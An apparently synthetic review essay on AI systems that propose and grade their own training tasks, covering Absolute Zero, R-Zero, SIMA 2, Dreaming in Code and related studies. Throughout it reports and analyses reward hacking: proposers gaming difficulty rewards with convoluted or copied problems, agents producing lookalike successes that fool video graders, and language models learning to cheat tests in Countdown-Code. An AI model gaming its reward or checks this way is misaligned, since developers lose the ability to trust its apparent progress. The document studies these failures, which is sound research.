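Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model to write small Python programs and answer questions about them. A question might give the program and its input and ask for the output, or give the output and ask for an input that would produce it. If the model solves a proposed task with success rate $s$, the proposer's reward is

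$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues say that moderately difficult tasks earn the most, but the reward formula gives more to harder ones. A task the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one it gets right half the time earns 0.5. A very hard task often produces no successes and then earns nothing, so with eight attempts the average reward is highest at a true success rate of about 26 percent. If the verifier could make mistakes, an impossible task whose wrong answers it accepted a quarter of the time would earn nearly the maximum average reward.

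Absolute Zero avoids that problem because it runs the program to get the correct answer. Before accepting a task, it also checks that the program runs without errors, doesn't use certain risky packages, and gives the same output twice. Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 40.2 to 50.4 percent on standard code and mathematics tests.

During one run with a Llama model, the proposer's reasoning included a plan to design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would baffle both machines and people. Zhao and colleagues flag this as a safety concern. The proposer's prompt asked for programs whose output is difficult to predict, so the model may just have been following instructions rather than responding to the difficulty reward.

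### Agreement instead of correct answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the external check. One model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one ten times. R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that gave that answer, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

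$$R = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|.$$

A question scores 1 if five of its ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree, and 0 if all ten agree. The Solver then trains on questions with between three and seven matching answers.

This reward measures agreement among the Solver's answers, which can differ for several reasons. The question may be at the right level of difficulty, or it may be so badly worded that half the answers follow one interpretation and half follow another. Both would earn the full reward. Huang and colleagues note that very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous or ill-posed question. The filter removes questions with very low agreement but keeps those that split the Solver's answers evenly. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses an even looser rule for problems without a known answer, giving the proposer a reward of 1 whenever some but not all of the solver's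 answers match.

Huang and colleagues checked R-Zero's labels against GPT-4o's answers and found that 79 percent were correct after the first round of training, 69 percent after the second and 63 percent after the third. The questions also became harder, as the Solver from the first round got 59 percent of the first batch right and 47 percent of the third. Label accuracy was lower when checked against Gemini's answers. The next table shows those figures for a 4-billion-parameter model, along with its average score on mathematics tests, and includes a version in which one model played both roles.

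| Round | Labels correct, separate models | Test score, separate models | Labels correct, shared model | Test score, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The separate models kept improving until the third round, when more than half of the labels were wrong, and then got worse. Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors are not the only cause, because a smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline when 70.6 percent of its labels were still correct. They suggest that a model trained only on its own output may lose diversity and amplify its biases.

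R-Zero is the closest existing test of the verifier calculation above, but it is inconclusive. The calculation predicts that the Challenger will drift toward questions that the Solver's vote misjudges. Label accuracy did fall, but it would also have fallen if the Challenger had only written harder questions that were still sound. When the same model set and answered the questions, the labels were less accurate from the start. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, which is a reason for caution about self-verification in general.

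### Gaming the difficulty score with a perfect verifier

A common response to these problems is to use an exact verifier. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) trains a model to write Rust programs with proofs that they are correct, and describes formal verification as a training signal that a model can't exploit. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) checks that each proposed problem is valid before measuring how often the solver succeeds, so invalid problems never get a difficulty score.

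These checks protect the solver's reward, but Bailey and colleagues show that the proposer can still game its own reward. Their system works in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. For each theorem the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer, called the Conjecturer, writes a related but easier one, which the solver attempts eight times. The Conjecturer earns nothing if all eight attempts fail or if the problem is among the easiest 30 percent in the batch. Otherwise it earns $1-s$.

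With this reward alone, the Conjecturer began producing many more problems of suitable difficulty after about 4 million attempted proofs. Most had long, convoluted conclusions of the form "A or B or C". The share of conclusions containing "or" rose above 80 percent, compared with less than 10 percent in the original theorems, and the average conclusion became almost ten times as long. The compiler had checked every proof correctly, and the problems were hard but solvable. However, they didn't help the solver prove the theorems that the researchers cared about.

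This is a clear case of proxy gaming by a task proposer, and it did not depend on a verifier error. Bailey and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed it because their training runs were too short. The tasks in a short demonstration of an automatic curriculum may therefore be a poor guide to the tasks it produces later.

### Better rewards for the proposer

Bailey and colleagues added a third model, the Guide, which scores each problem for clarity and relevance to the unsolved theorem. The Conjecturer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. With the Guide, the problems stayed about as long as the original theorems and rarely used "or". The researchers estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 percent of the 3,323 theorems with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. The gap is small, since they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, but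 the version with the Guide led throughout training.

The Guide also depended on human oversight. During a long test run, the researchers read the generated problems and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. The Guide doesn't learn, so the Conjecturer could in principle find a weakness that the instructions don't cover.

*CompassPlay* (2026) drops difficulty as the main reward because two tasks with the same success rate can teach very different things. A more direct method, SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks and rewards the proposer if the copy improves on a reference set. This measures the improvement the designers want, but it takes a lot of compute. In the paper's reimplementation, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of CompassPlay took 95.

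CompassPlay estimates the benefit without the extra training. It calculates the direction in which a proposed task would change the solver's weights and the direction that would improve performance on reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between these directions, so it is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Compared with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, this raised average accuracy by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, although the mathematics results varied a lot among the three runs.

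The new reward could also be gamed. In a Lean experiment, the proposer was given the theorem whose proof served as the reference, and the easiest way to match the reference's direction was to copy the theorem. By the 75th round, 96 percent of the eligible proposals were near-copies, often with only the names changed. With the difficulty reward, that share had dropped below 1 percent by the 40th round. The copying was suppressed when the new reward was multiplied by a score for how much a proposal's wording differed from the original. In the coding experiment, the proposer was never given the reference problems, so it could not copy them.

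Training a proposer still tends to be worthwhile. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, an untrained Conjecturer did worse than the trained one that had degenerated, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the untrained one produced. With R-Zero, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9 on mathematics tests, compared with 45.0 when the Challenger was untrained. The CompassPlay experiments are less favourable. Compared with a version that didn't reward the proposer, Absolute Zero's difficulty reward added about two points on coding and slightly lowered the average on mathematics, though the comparison version was run only once.

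Much less is known about trained proposers for agents that act over many steps. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) adapts R-Zero to agents that use tools to answer questions about images, and criticizes R-Zero's reward for measuring only how confused the solver is. A confusing question may not require a tool or teach the agent to use one. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains a proposer for long interactive tasks. It accepts a task only if the task has a checklist without redundant steps and mentions only applications or objects that the proposer found while exploring. The second requirement, like Alice's demonstrations, ties tasks to what exists in the environment.

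During training, the share of Explorer-Zero's proposals that passed the filter rose from about 45 to 80 percent, and the task descriptions grew from about 25 to 35 tokens (words or parts of words). The tasks may have improved, or the proposer may have learned what the filter accepts. The paper warns that length doesn't establish quality and relies on separate tests of whether the tasks are useful.

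Bailey and colleagues say that extending their method to embodied control would require the proposer to supply a goal, a simulated environment and a reward function, perhaps with a vision-language model as the judge. In Lean, the compiler provides the reward for every problem. An embodied version would therefore introduce the verifier errors discussed above, and a proposer can game the difficulty score even without those errors.

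### Predicting what practice will lead to

A language model may be more useful for predicting what a task will lead to than for judging how hard it is. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (October 2026) tests this in Craftax. It first shows that choosing the task with the most expected progress is the best policy if all tasks matter equally, practice on one doesn't affect performance on others, and practice now doesn't change how fast the agent can learn later. The last two conditions are false in most games, and a good curriculum takes advantage of that.

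The researchers wrote 256 goals and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash, before any training, which goals would help the agent learn which others. They asked five times, with the goals in different orders, and gave each link a strength equal to the share of passes in which the model included it. A goal's downstream potential $D$ adds up what it could contribute to goals that the agent hasn't yet mastered. A direct link of full strength counts for 0.3 times the later goal's importance, and a chain of two such links for 0.09 times. If $w$ is the importance of the goal itself and $LP$ its measured learning progress, its score is

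$$S = \sqrt{|LP|}\,(w + D),$$

after rescaling $w$ and $D$ to make them comparable. The agent's results supply the first factor, and the model's predictions enter through $D$.

This score is zero for any goal on which the agent has made no progress, so for each harder goal the model also named up to three others that would show the agent was ready for it. For example, skill at collecting 32 wood suggests that the agent is ready to try for 64. The curriculum chose 80 percent of its goals by the main score, 10 percent from those the agent seemed ready for, and 10 percent at random.

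In one set of experiments, only a single target goal counted, and the other 255 were available for practice. The table shows the average success rates over five runs after about 1.5 billion steps:

| Target | Learning progress alone | With the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Have at least 64 wood | 0% | 17% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended with similar success rates, but the method with predictions learned faster. Agents that practised only the target had no success on any of the four targets at the end of training.

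These differences are large, but learning progress alone is a weak baseline when only one goal counts. Until the agent makes progress on the target, that curriculum chooses among the other 255 goals at random. Results also varied considerably between runs. As a control, the researchers shuffled the goal labels on the links, which should have made them useless, but some of the benefit remained. In the successful shuffled runs for the dungeon and the furnace, the shuffled links still happened to favour a necessary step, such as getting a wooden pickaxe. So the predictions may not need to be very accurate to help.

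When all 256 goals counted equally, the predictions helped less. With them, an agent that could use only the game's basic actions learned somewhat faster early on but finished at about the same level as with learning progress alone. A second agent could reuse behaviour it had learned for other goals as a subroutine, much as Voyager calls stored skills. With the predictions, its final average success rate was 31.3 percent instead of 25.5 percent, and it had at least some success on 41.3 percent of the goals instead of 31.6 percent.

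The setup avoids two of the problems that affected the trained proposers. The game determines success, so a fallible judge cannot inflate the learning progress. Gemini made its predictions once, before training, and was not rewarded for them, so training could not teach it to make more errors, though the errors it did make could still waste practice.

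## Training an agent on tasks that a model sets and grades

Voyager tries each task at most four times, and the critic's grades don't change GPT-4's weights. When an agent is trained on the grades, each one changes its policy slightly, and the changes accumulate over a very large number of attempts. Any behaviour that earns good grades becomes more common, whether or not it completes the task.

### How training amplifies a grader's mistakes

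Suppose an agent in a village game has to build a shelter. At first it succeeds in 2 percent of attempts. In another 2 percent it walks up to an existing shelter and stops, which looks like success on video. The grader approves 95 percent of the real successes, all of the attempts that end at an existing shelter, and none of the others.

In a standard idealization of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the share of each behaviour $b$ by a factor that depends on its average reward $r(b)$:

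$$\pi_k(b) = \frac{\pi_0(b)\,e^{k\,r(b)}}{\sum_{b'} \pi_0(b')\,e^{k\,r(b')}}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $k$ measures how hard training has pushed. With an approval worth 1 and a rejection worth 0, the invented agent changes as follows:

| Training pressure $k$ | Attempts the grader approves | Real successes | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 66% | 30% | 37% |
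| 10 | 98% | 38% | 62% |
| 50 | over 99% | 8% | 92% |

At first the agent improves, because real successes and lookalikes (failures that the grader mistakes for successes) both replace plain failures. Once few plain failures remain, the agent can raise its grade only by replacing real successes, which the grader sometimes rejects, with lookalikes, which it always approves. The approval rate then keeps rising while the real success rate falls. If the agent instead retried until the grader approved, real successes and lookalikes would be about equally common among the approved attempts, however many retries it had.

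A grader that makes random mistakes does much less damage. If it approved one failure in ten by chance, no way of failing would earn more reward than another, and real success would still earn the most. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of language models that train on automatically checked answers, describes evidence for this. In one experiment, random errors in up to 20 percent of the verdicts left performance within one point of training on correct verdicts. According to another analysis, such errors slow learning but don't change the final result, provided the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

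*Wrong the Same Way* tests shortcuts that the verifier accepts consistently, and finds that gaming increases with the number of prompts on which the same shortcut works. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the model, so it comes from sharing weights between prompts. The size of the training steps could also determine whether gaming rose or fell overall. The experiments did not use embodied agents, but an agent that practises many tasks under one video judge also shares its weights across them. A way of looking successful that works on most of those tasks would be such a shortcut.

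### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Researchers call the rise and fall in the table reward over-optimization. The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized a language model against the smaller models, whose scores served as the proxy.

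Let $d$ be the distance between the trained policy and the starting one, defined as the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, true quality followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting policy and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$, or about 2.7, times that distance. Beyond that point the trained model is worse than the one the researchers started with. Larger reward models generally allowed more improvement before the decline.

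By the same measure, four attempts are a weak form of optimization. Choosing the best of four independent samples moves a policy by at most 0.8, compared with about 2.4 for the best of 1,000. Voyager's retries are not independent, since each one uses the critic's advice, but Voyager stops as soon as the critic approves. Reinforcement learning has no similar cap unless the designers stop it or penalize large changes to the policy.

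With a weak enough grader, an agent may never get better at the task itself. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent on an assembly task, Assemble-Nut, using a vision-language model's judgments as the reward. The model often rewarded the agent before it had finished. The predicted reward rose during training, so a developer who could see only the model's grades would have concluded that training was going well, but the agent never completed the task according to the environment's own record.

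In the CriticHack robot study, real success and one kind of failure both rose by about ten points, so its result falls between this one and an improvement with no added failures. The outcome probably depends on how often the agent succeeds before training and on whether it can find an easier behaviour that the judge also accepts.

Evidence from language agents that use software tools supports the same conclusion. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared closely related models that differed in their post-training, the training after a model has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning during post-training was associated with substantially higher rates of proxy gaming on the same tasks.

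Self-graded training can also teach an agent from bad examples. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models mathematical puzzles with a test that a model could pass without solving the puzzle. When only 1 percent of the worked examples in an earlier training stage cheated in this way, the models learned to cheat, and the behavior resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. If an agent trains on its own approved attempts, the share approved wrongly could easily exceed 1 percent, given the error rates of the model judges described earlier. Most of those attempts would probably be ordinary failures rather than cheating, so they may do less harm than the examples in *Countdown-Code*.

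### SIMA 2's self-improvement loop

The best-known embodied agent that trains on tasks a model sets and grades is Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025). It plays three-dimensional games from the screen, using keyboard and mouse actions, without access to the game's internal state. It is the language model Gemini Flash-Lite, fine-tuned mainly on recordings of people playing. Without this fine-tuning, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2 percent of the test tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 percent.

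After the initial training, the agent can go on learning in a new game without human demonstrations:

1. A Gemini model called the task setter looks at the current situation and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A separate Gemini model, the reward model, watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
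4. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle begins again. The task setter can also receive evaluation results, so that it sets more tasks on weak skills.

The reward model scores attempts using a written rubric that covers several aspects of performance, including whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The SIMA Team adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with human preferences in a small dataset of paired attempts.

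This calibration makes the scores more credible, but it doesn't by itself justify the threshold of 50, because a preference between two attempts doesn't show whether either one succeeded. The attempts in the dataset also predate the self-improvement they are used to guide. Training pushes the agent toward whatever scores highest, and people may never have compared attempts of that kind. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, and addressing it would require fresh human ratings as training continues.

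### Improvement according to the reward model

The SIMA Team tested the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. To separate learning from task selection, they first used a fixed list of tasks set by people, such as gathering berries, extinguishing a campfire, walking to a rain collector and opening a workshop hut's menu. At first, the agent scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After repeated training rounds, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.

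The same reward model produced both the training signal and these results, so the rise shows that the agent learned to earn higher scores. It could have done so by playing better, by behaving in ways that the model misjudges, or both. In the Assemble-Nut experiment, a graph of the model's scores would also have shown an improving agent.

The human comparison doesn't settle the question. The reward model graded people and the agent under the same rubric, but only the agent had trained on the model's grades. The rubric also rewards direct action, so an agent that has practised a short list of tasks may outscore a person who completes them just as reliably but looks around first.

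Much of the improvement seems to have been real. The tasks were mostly simple and visible, the kind video judges score best, and the SIMA Team shows recordings of new skills, including extinguishing a campfire. But the team could have measured the improvement more independently. Elsewhere in the paper, it used programs that read on-screen text to score SIMA 2 in ASKA, and for several other games it had five people rate each video. Using either method on even part of the fixed list would have shown whether real success rose along with the scores.

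### More independent tests of SIMA 2

In a second experiment, the task setter chose the tasks. The SIMA Team prompted it to focus on skills needed to progress through ASKA, and it used the reward model's evaluations to find the agent's weaknesses. The agent initially struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike those in its training games, but learned to use the menu after the task setter gave it more practice.

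Even if grading errors don't distort the agent's training directly, they can lead the task setter to drop a skill that the agent hasn't learned or keep assigning one that the agent has. The same can happen with Voyager's proposer.

The final test depended less on the reward model. People instructed the agent, step by step, to progress through ASKA's technology tree, in which each new tool or building requires earlier ones. The self-improved agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within the hour allowed. The game requires the right materials for a shelter, so the agent could not have built one just by getting high scores from the reward model. Because people planned the steps, the test shows only that the agent had learned to carry them out.

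The SIMA Team also ran the loop in Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive world as video. They trained the agent in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then tested it in natural scenes, on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. The table shows who scored each experiment.

| Experiment | Who set the tasks | How success was determined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
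| Fixed tasks in ASKA | People | Gemini reward model, also used in training | From under a quarter of tasks to all of them |
| ASKA technology tree | People | Progress in the game | Much further than before, up to a shelter |
| Urban Genie 3 scenes | A fixed set of tasks | Gemini reward model, also used in training | Higher scores on nearly all tasks, often by 25 points or more |
| Natural Genie 3 scenes | A fixed set of tasks | No separate judge named, so probably the same reward model | Higher scores on most tasks |

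The results in natural scenes show that the agent had not merely memorized the places where it trained. It may still have been gaming the proxy, because behaviour that misleads a judge in a city may also mislead it in a forest. People would have to score the Genie 3 tests to settle this, because Genie 3 produces images rather than running a conventional game, so it has no inventory or list of objects for a program to check.

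An earlier stage of SIMA 2's training avoided most of these problems. People explored the training games and suggested tasks, each with a saved game state, an instruction and a program that tests for success, called a verification function. The SIMA Team removed tasks that a person could not complete within the time limit, including any that were impossible.

In commercial games, the SIMA Team's automatic tests often rely on on-screen text, which can appear briefly by accident. For the evaluations, the team required the text to stay visible for several seconds, and on some tasks limited how much the agent could do after finishing. SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's average success rate both on the automatic tests and on tasks that people judged from video. The similar gains on both are good evidence that the training as a whole produced real skill. The later loop exists largely to avoid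 writing an automatic test for every task.

### Rewards written as code

Researchers can also have a language model write the reward itself as code, but the code may reward the wrong behaviour.

*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) describes such an error in a task where two robot arms lift a pot together. A language model divided the task into stages and wrote a reward for each. For a preliminary 5-centimetre lift, the reward combined the square of the pot's height, weighted 80, with a term for keeping the pot level, weighted 2. After training, the pot never reached the required height.

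The sizes of the reward terms suggest why. If the code measured height in metres, the agent earned 80 × 0.05² = 0.2 points for lifting the pot 5 centimetres. If the balance term could reach 1 before weighting, the agent earned 2 points for keeping the pot level on the table. Lifting the pot risked tilting it, so leaving it on the table was the safest way to earn most of the reward.

A vision-language model analyzed graphs of each part of the reward and flagged the lifting term as too weak. The language model then removed the square, raised the lifting weight to 200 and halved the balance weight. Under the same assumptions, the lift now earned 10 points and balance at most 1, and the next policy succeeded. The loop could correct this error because a judge separate from the reward detected that the robots were failing.

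Choi and colleagues checked that judge against the simulator on 35 attempts at the final tasks. It passed 7 of the 12 successes and none of the 23 failures. Rejecting good policies mainly wastes training time here, because the system keeps earlier policies and can return to them. But with only 23 failures in the sample, the judge could plausibly pass as many as 12 percent of failures, and the researchers didn't measure its accuracy on the intermediate stages, where it makes most of its decisions. The judge also received numerical records of the robots' positions and relied on them more than on the images, so the result is weak evidence about judges that have only video.

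Even a correct success test can leave out something the designers want. The pot task counts as complete when the pot is more than 10 centimetres up and tilted by no more than 30 degrees. Robot arms trained with Eureka, which uses a language model to search for a reward for the final task, lifted the pot in contorted positions that Choi and colleagues consider hard to transfer to real robots. CRAFT's staged training produced more natural movements and succeeded in 95 percent of tests, compared with 41 percent for Eureka, counting the best three of five training runs for each method.

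OMNI-EPIC gives a language model even more control. The model writes the simulated world, the reward and the test of success, and an agent trains on the result. If the model misinterprets a task, the reward and the test may contain the same error, and the agent will then appear to have learned the task when it has not. *Dreaming in Code* describes OMNI-EPIC as a search for isolated, interesting behaviours. Such errors are hard to notice in a search of this kind because the agent does not have to do well on any single outside task.

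### How Dreaming in Code generates levels

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, the language model Qwen3-235B writes each level, a modified version of the game Craftax, as a Python program that runs in the game's existing engine. The program can change the starting conditions, such as the map, nearby creatures and the agent's supplies, as well as rules, such as how much damage an enemy does.

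The model also sets the goal, but has to build it from Craftax's achievements, such as making iron armour. The game engine already records these, so the model can't introduce a faulty test for whether the agent made the armour, although it can still choose a useless or impossible goal.

The system creates and selects levels in the following way:

1. It picks an earlier level as a parent. The agent must succeed on the parent at least half the time, and must succeed less than a quarter of the time on every level already derived from it. Among these candidates, it favours those with high learnability.
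2. The language model receives the parent's description and the agent's success rates on the parent and on the original game. It describes a new level, then writes the code.
3. The agent plays briefly in the new level. The system discards the level if the code crashes, without asking the model to repair it.
4. The surviving levels enter training and an archive. The system later replays archived levels, favouring those with high learnability and those it hasn't used for a long time.

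The third step checks only that the program runs, so a level with an impossible goal can pass. If the success test is correct, the agent will never succeed on that level, so the level's learnability will be zero. It will waste some training time, but the system will rarely replay it and can't use it as a parent.

In one lineage, an early level supplied ready-made workstations and extra materials so the agent could practise making iron armour. Once the agent did well, the model wrote a harder version that removed this help and added to the goal.

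### Agents that ignored the assigned task

The designers had to deal with proxy gaming in the generated levels. Craftax gives many easy rewards early in the game, such as for eating or gathering resources, and agents collected these and ignored the assigned goal.

This also corrupted the difficulty estimates. A level that the agent ignored had the same low success rate as one that was too hard, so the language model could not distinguish the two. It might then make the task easier, although the agent had never tried it.

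*Dreaming in Code* solved this with a bonus for completing the goal. The bonus is at least twice the agent's average score on the original game in the previous training cycle, so an agent that averaged 20 gets a bonus of at least 40. The size matters because completing the goal ends the episode, and the agent gives up any rewards it could have collected afterwards. The system also gives no reward for achievements that the level supplies at the start.

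The language model sets the goal but does not control the size of the bonus. This separation is useful because a model that wrote the whole reward could repeat the kind of weighting error that kept the pot on the table.

### Results on the original game

The researchers compared agents after 2 billion steps, counting those in both the generated levels and the original game. They tested every agent on 1,024 Craftax worlds it had not trained on, with the game's ordinary rules and rewards. The full method used eight training runs, and the variants below it used five.

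| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model, 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| Smaller language model, 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Model sets goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| Original game only, no curriculum | 41.59 |
| Model receives no information about the agent's progress | 41.12 |

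The full method scored 17 percent higher than the strongest baseline, which trained only on the original game. The difference was larger on some difficult skills. The agent made iron armour in 47 percent of episodes, compared with 15 percent for the best baseline, and reached the Gnomish Mines, the second floor below the surface, in 32 percent, compared with 9 percent. It defeated a gnome warrior in 15 percent of episodes, which no baseline managed.

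Much of the benefit came from changing the game world, such as by giving the agent supplies it couldn't yet obtain. Setting goals without that help added only about one point. The agent in the last row also trained on a steady supply of generated levels, yet it did no better on the original game than an agent with no curriculum.

### Why a fixed outside game helps

Success on generated tasks can't show whether an agent is improving, because the tasks change too. In *Dreaming in Code*, the average success rate on the training levels stayed near 50 percent. The researchers infer that difficulty kept pace with the agent's ability, and the scores on the original game support this inference. But a generator could also keep the rate near 50 percent with obscure tasks that teach nothing useful, or with levels whose outcome depends on luck, a weakness that *Dreaming in Code* acknowledges.

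Craftax's own worlds and rewards, in contrast, don't change with the curriculum. If the agent learns to exploit an error in a generated level, or adapts to weakened enemies, that ability won't help much under the ordinary rules. If the generator drifts toward useless tasks, the score on the original game will stop rising. ASKA's technology tree played a similar role for SIMA 2. *Dreaming in Code* also devotes 20 percent of training to the original game, which gives the agent regular practice under its rules and provides the language model with data on the agent's progress there.

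The original game's score is still a proxy, but a fairly robust one. Its maximum of 226 is the sum of the points for 67 different achievements, so an agent gains almost nothing by repeating one of them, unlike the boat in CoastRunners. The bigger problem is that agents with similar average scores can have very different skills. Choosing parent levels at random lowered the average score by only about two points, but it cut the agent's success rate against gnome warriors from 14.7 to 0.6 percent.

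Testing on a fixed game also won't reveal every fault. If an agent games a generated level in 10 percent of its practice and learns useful skills in the rest, its score on the original game will probably still rise. Researchers would have to examine the levels and recordings to find the gaming. Some open-ended systems also aim at behaviours that no existing game tests, so they have no obvious equivalent of Craftax.

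### A curriculum without a language model

The results show that a generated curriculum can help, but they don't show that a language model has to write it. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule-based alternative on Craftax, using the same type of learning agent as *Dreaming in Code*. The program draws tasks from a fixed list of achievements. It records the agent's supplies and progress at the end of each training session and uses them to set up later practice, so an agent that once reached a deep floor can start there again.

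The rules also adjust the difficulty of some tasks by starting the game with easier conditions, such as weaker enemies. If the agent's recent success rate reaches 85 percent, the program moves the conditions slightly closer to those of the ordinary game, and if the rate falls below 40 percent, it makes them easier again. Each task's priority is its learnability multiplied by the value of the unmastered achievements it leads to. Like *Dreaming in Code*, the method has the agent keep practicing on the original game some of the time and adds a bonus reward for completing the assigned task.

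After about 2 billion steps, three runs using the rules averaged 46.70 and a second three averaged 46.08, compared with 41.91 for agents trained only on the original game. *Dreaming in Code* gained about 7 points over its own baseline, so the rules produced roughly 60 to 70 percent of that gain without a language model. Both averages were also slightly higher than the score *Dreaming in Code* reached with its 80-billion-parameter model.

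These comparisons are approximate because the two studies used different software versions and testing procedures, and Zhu and colleagues did fewer training runs. They tested each agent ten times in each of 1,024 worlds, which measures a given agent precisely but doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. The two studies' baselines are close, at 41.59 and 41.91, which is some evidence that the setups are similar.

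The rules also contain a lot of human knowledge about Craftax, including its recipes, its floors and which achievements depend on others. The language model in *Dreaming in Code* also received information about the game, but nobody had to work out every task in advance. Rules may be good enough for a well-understood game, but someone would have to rewrite them for a new world.

It is less clear which rules matter. Removing the agent's saved progress lowered the average score to 46.42, and freezing the difficulty settings lowered it to 46.10, both within the usual variation. Removing both lowered it to 45.14, with one excellent run and two weaker ones. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a simpler curriculum with the same help, such as one that chooses tasks at random, so the priority formula may contribute little.

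Their experiments with a 14-billion-parameter language model show that a rule meant to control difficulty can hold an agent back. One version allowed a task only after the agent had reached a 30 percent success rate on each of the task's prerequisites. In the first runs, the agent entered the Gnomish Mines at most 20 percent of the time, so 27 of the 67 achievements remained locked, including defeating the creatures that live there. The average score was about the same with this rule and several related restrictions (44.0) as without them (43.9), but the success rate against gnome warriors was 1.6 percent with them and 15.1 percent without.

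In all three runs with a randomly shuffled list of prerequisites, the agents learned the mine skills that the correct list had kept them from learning. The correct list described the game accurately, but the 30 percent threshold used an estimate of the agents' readiness to block practice they needed.

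## Does proposing open-ended tasks reduce proxy gaming?

Open-endedness research studies systems that keep producing new challenges and solutions instead of working toward one fixed goal. Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who are among the field's best-known researchers, all worked on POET. Their work is the main source of the idea that an agent may do better without a single objective.

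Dharna and colleagues explain that an agent pursuing one reward can get stuck because the path to a good solution often passes through states that score badly. This happened to the walkers trained directly on POET's hard courses. In novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley developed, odd, low-scoring behaviour can become a stepping stone to something useful.

This argument is about getting stuck, not proxy gaming. To extend it to proxy gaming, we also have to assume that the agent never optimizes a single reward for long, that a shortcut for one task rarely helps with the next, and that stored skills have to work again later. Each of these claims is partly true. But Dharna and colleagues, including Lehman and Clune, describe several open-ended systems that gamed their objectives, so at least Lehman and Clune don't treat open-endedness as full protection.

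### Less time on each reward

The boat in CoastRunners was trained on the same score throughout, so it had the whole of training to perfect one way of exploiting it. Voyager tries at most four rounds of code on each task before moving on, so it has little time to find and perfect an exploit if the task has a loophole.

The verifier stays the same when the task changes. Even if an agent in training attempts each of 1,000 tasks only 100 times, the verifier grades all 100,000 attempts, and the agent can gradually learn what it scores highly. The agent can then exploit a flaw in the verifier on many tasks. SIMA 2 faces this risk because one Gemini reward model grades all its practice.

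Dharna and colleagues describe a case from Rainbow Teaming, a system that searches for many different kinds of prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. In the first version, the search found prompts that made the reward model classify safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled up with attacks that didn't work. Collecting varied prompts didn't prevent this, because a single reward model scored them all. A judge that compared answers instead of scoring them was harder to exploit.

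The simulator also stays the same when the tasks change. In a hide-and-seek experiment from 2020, two teams of agents kept setting each other new problems as each adapted to the other's strategies. Both teams eventually exploited the physics engine. The seekers learned to ride on boxes to get past the hiders' forts, and the hiders pushed ramps out through the walls so the seekers couldn't use them.

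### Shortcuts that carry over

A trick that exploits one task, such as circling a lagoon in a boat race, may not work in others, so an agent that practises many tasks should gain more by following each instruction than by repeating the trick. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) gives some support for this. Its agents trained on many goals in simulated games, always with one goal per episode. In 500 simple test tasks, the goal changed partway through, and the agents did almost exactly as well as when they started afresh with the new goal. They had evidently learned to respond to the goal instead of carrying out a fixed routine. However, the experiment did not test whether they would exploit a faulty measure of success.

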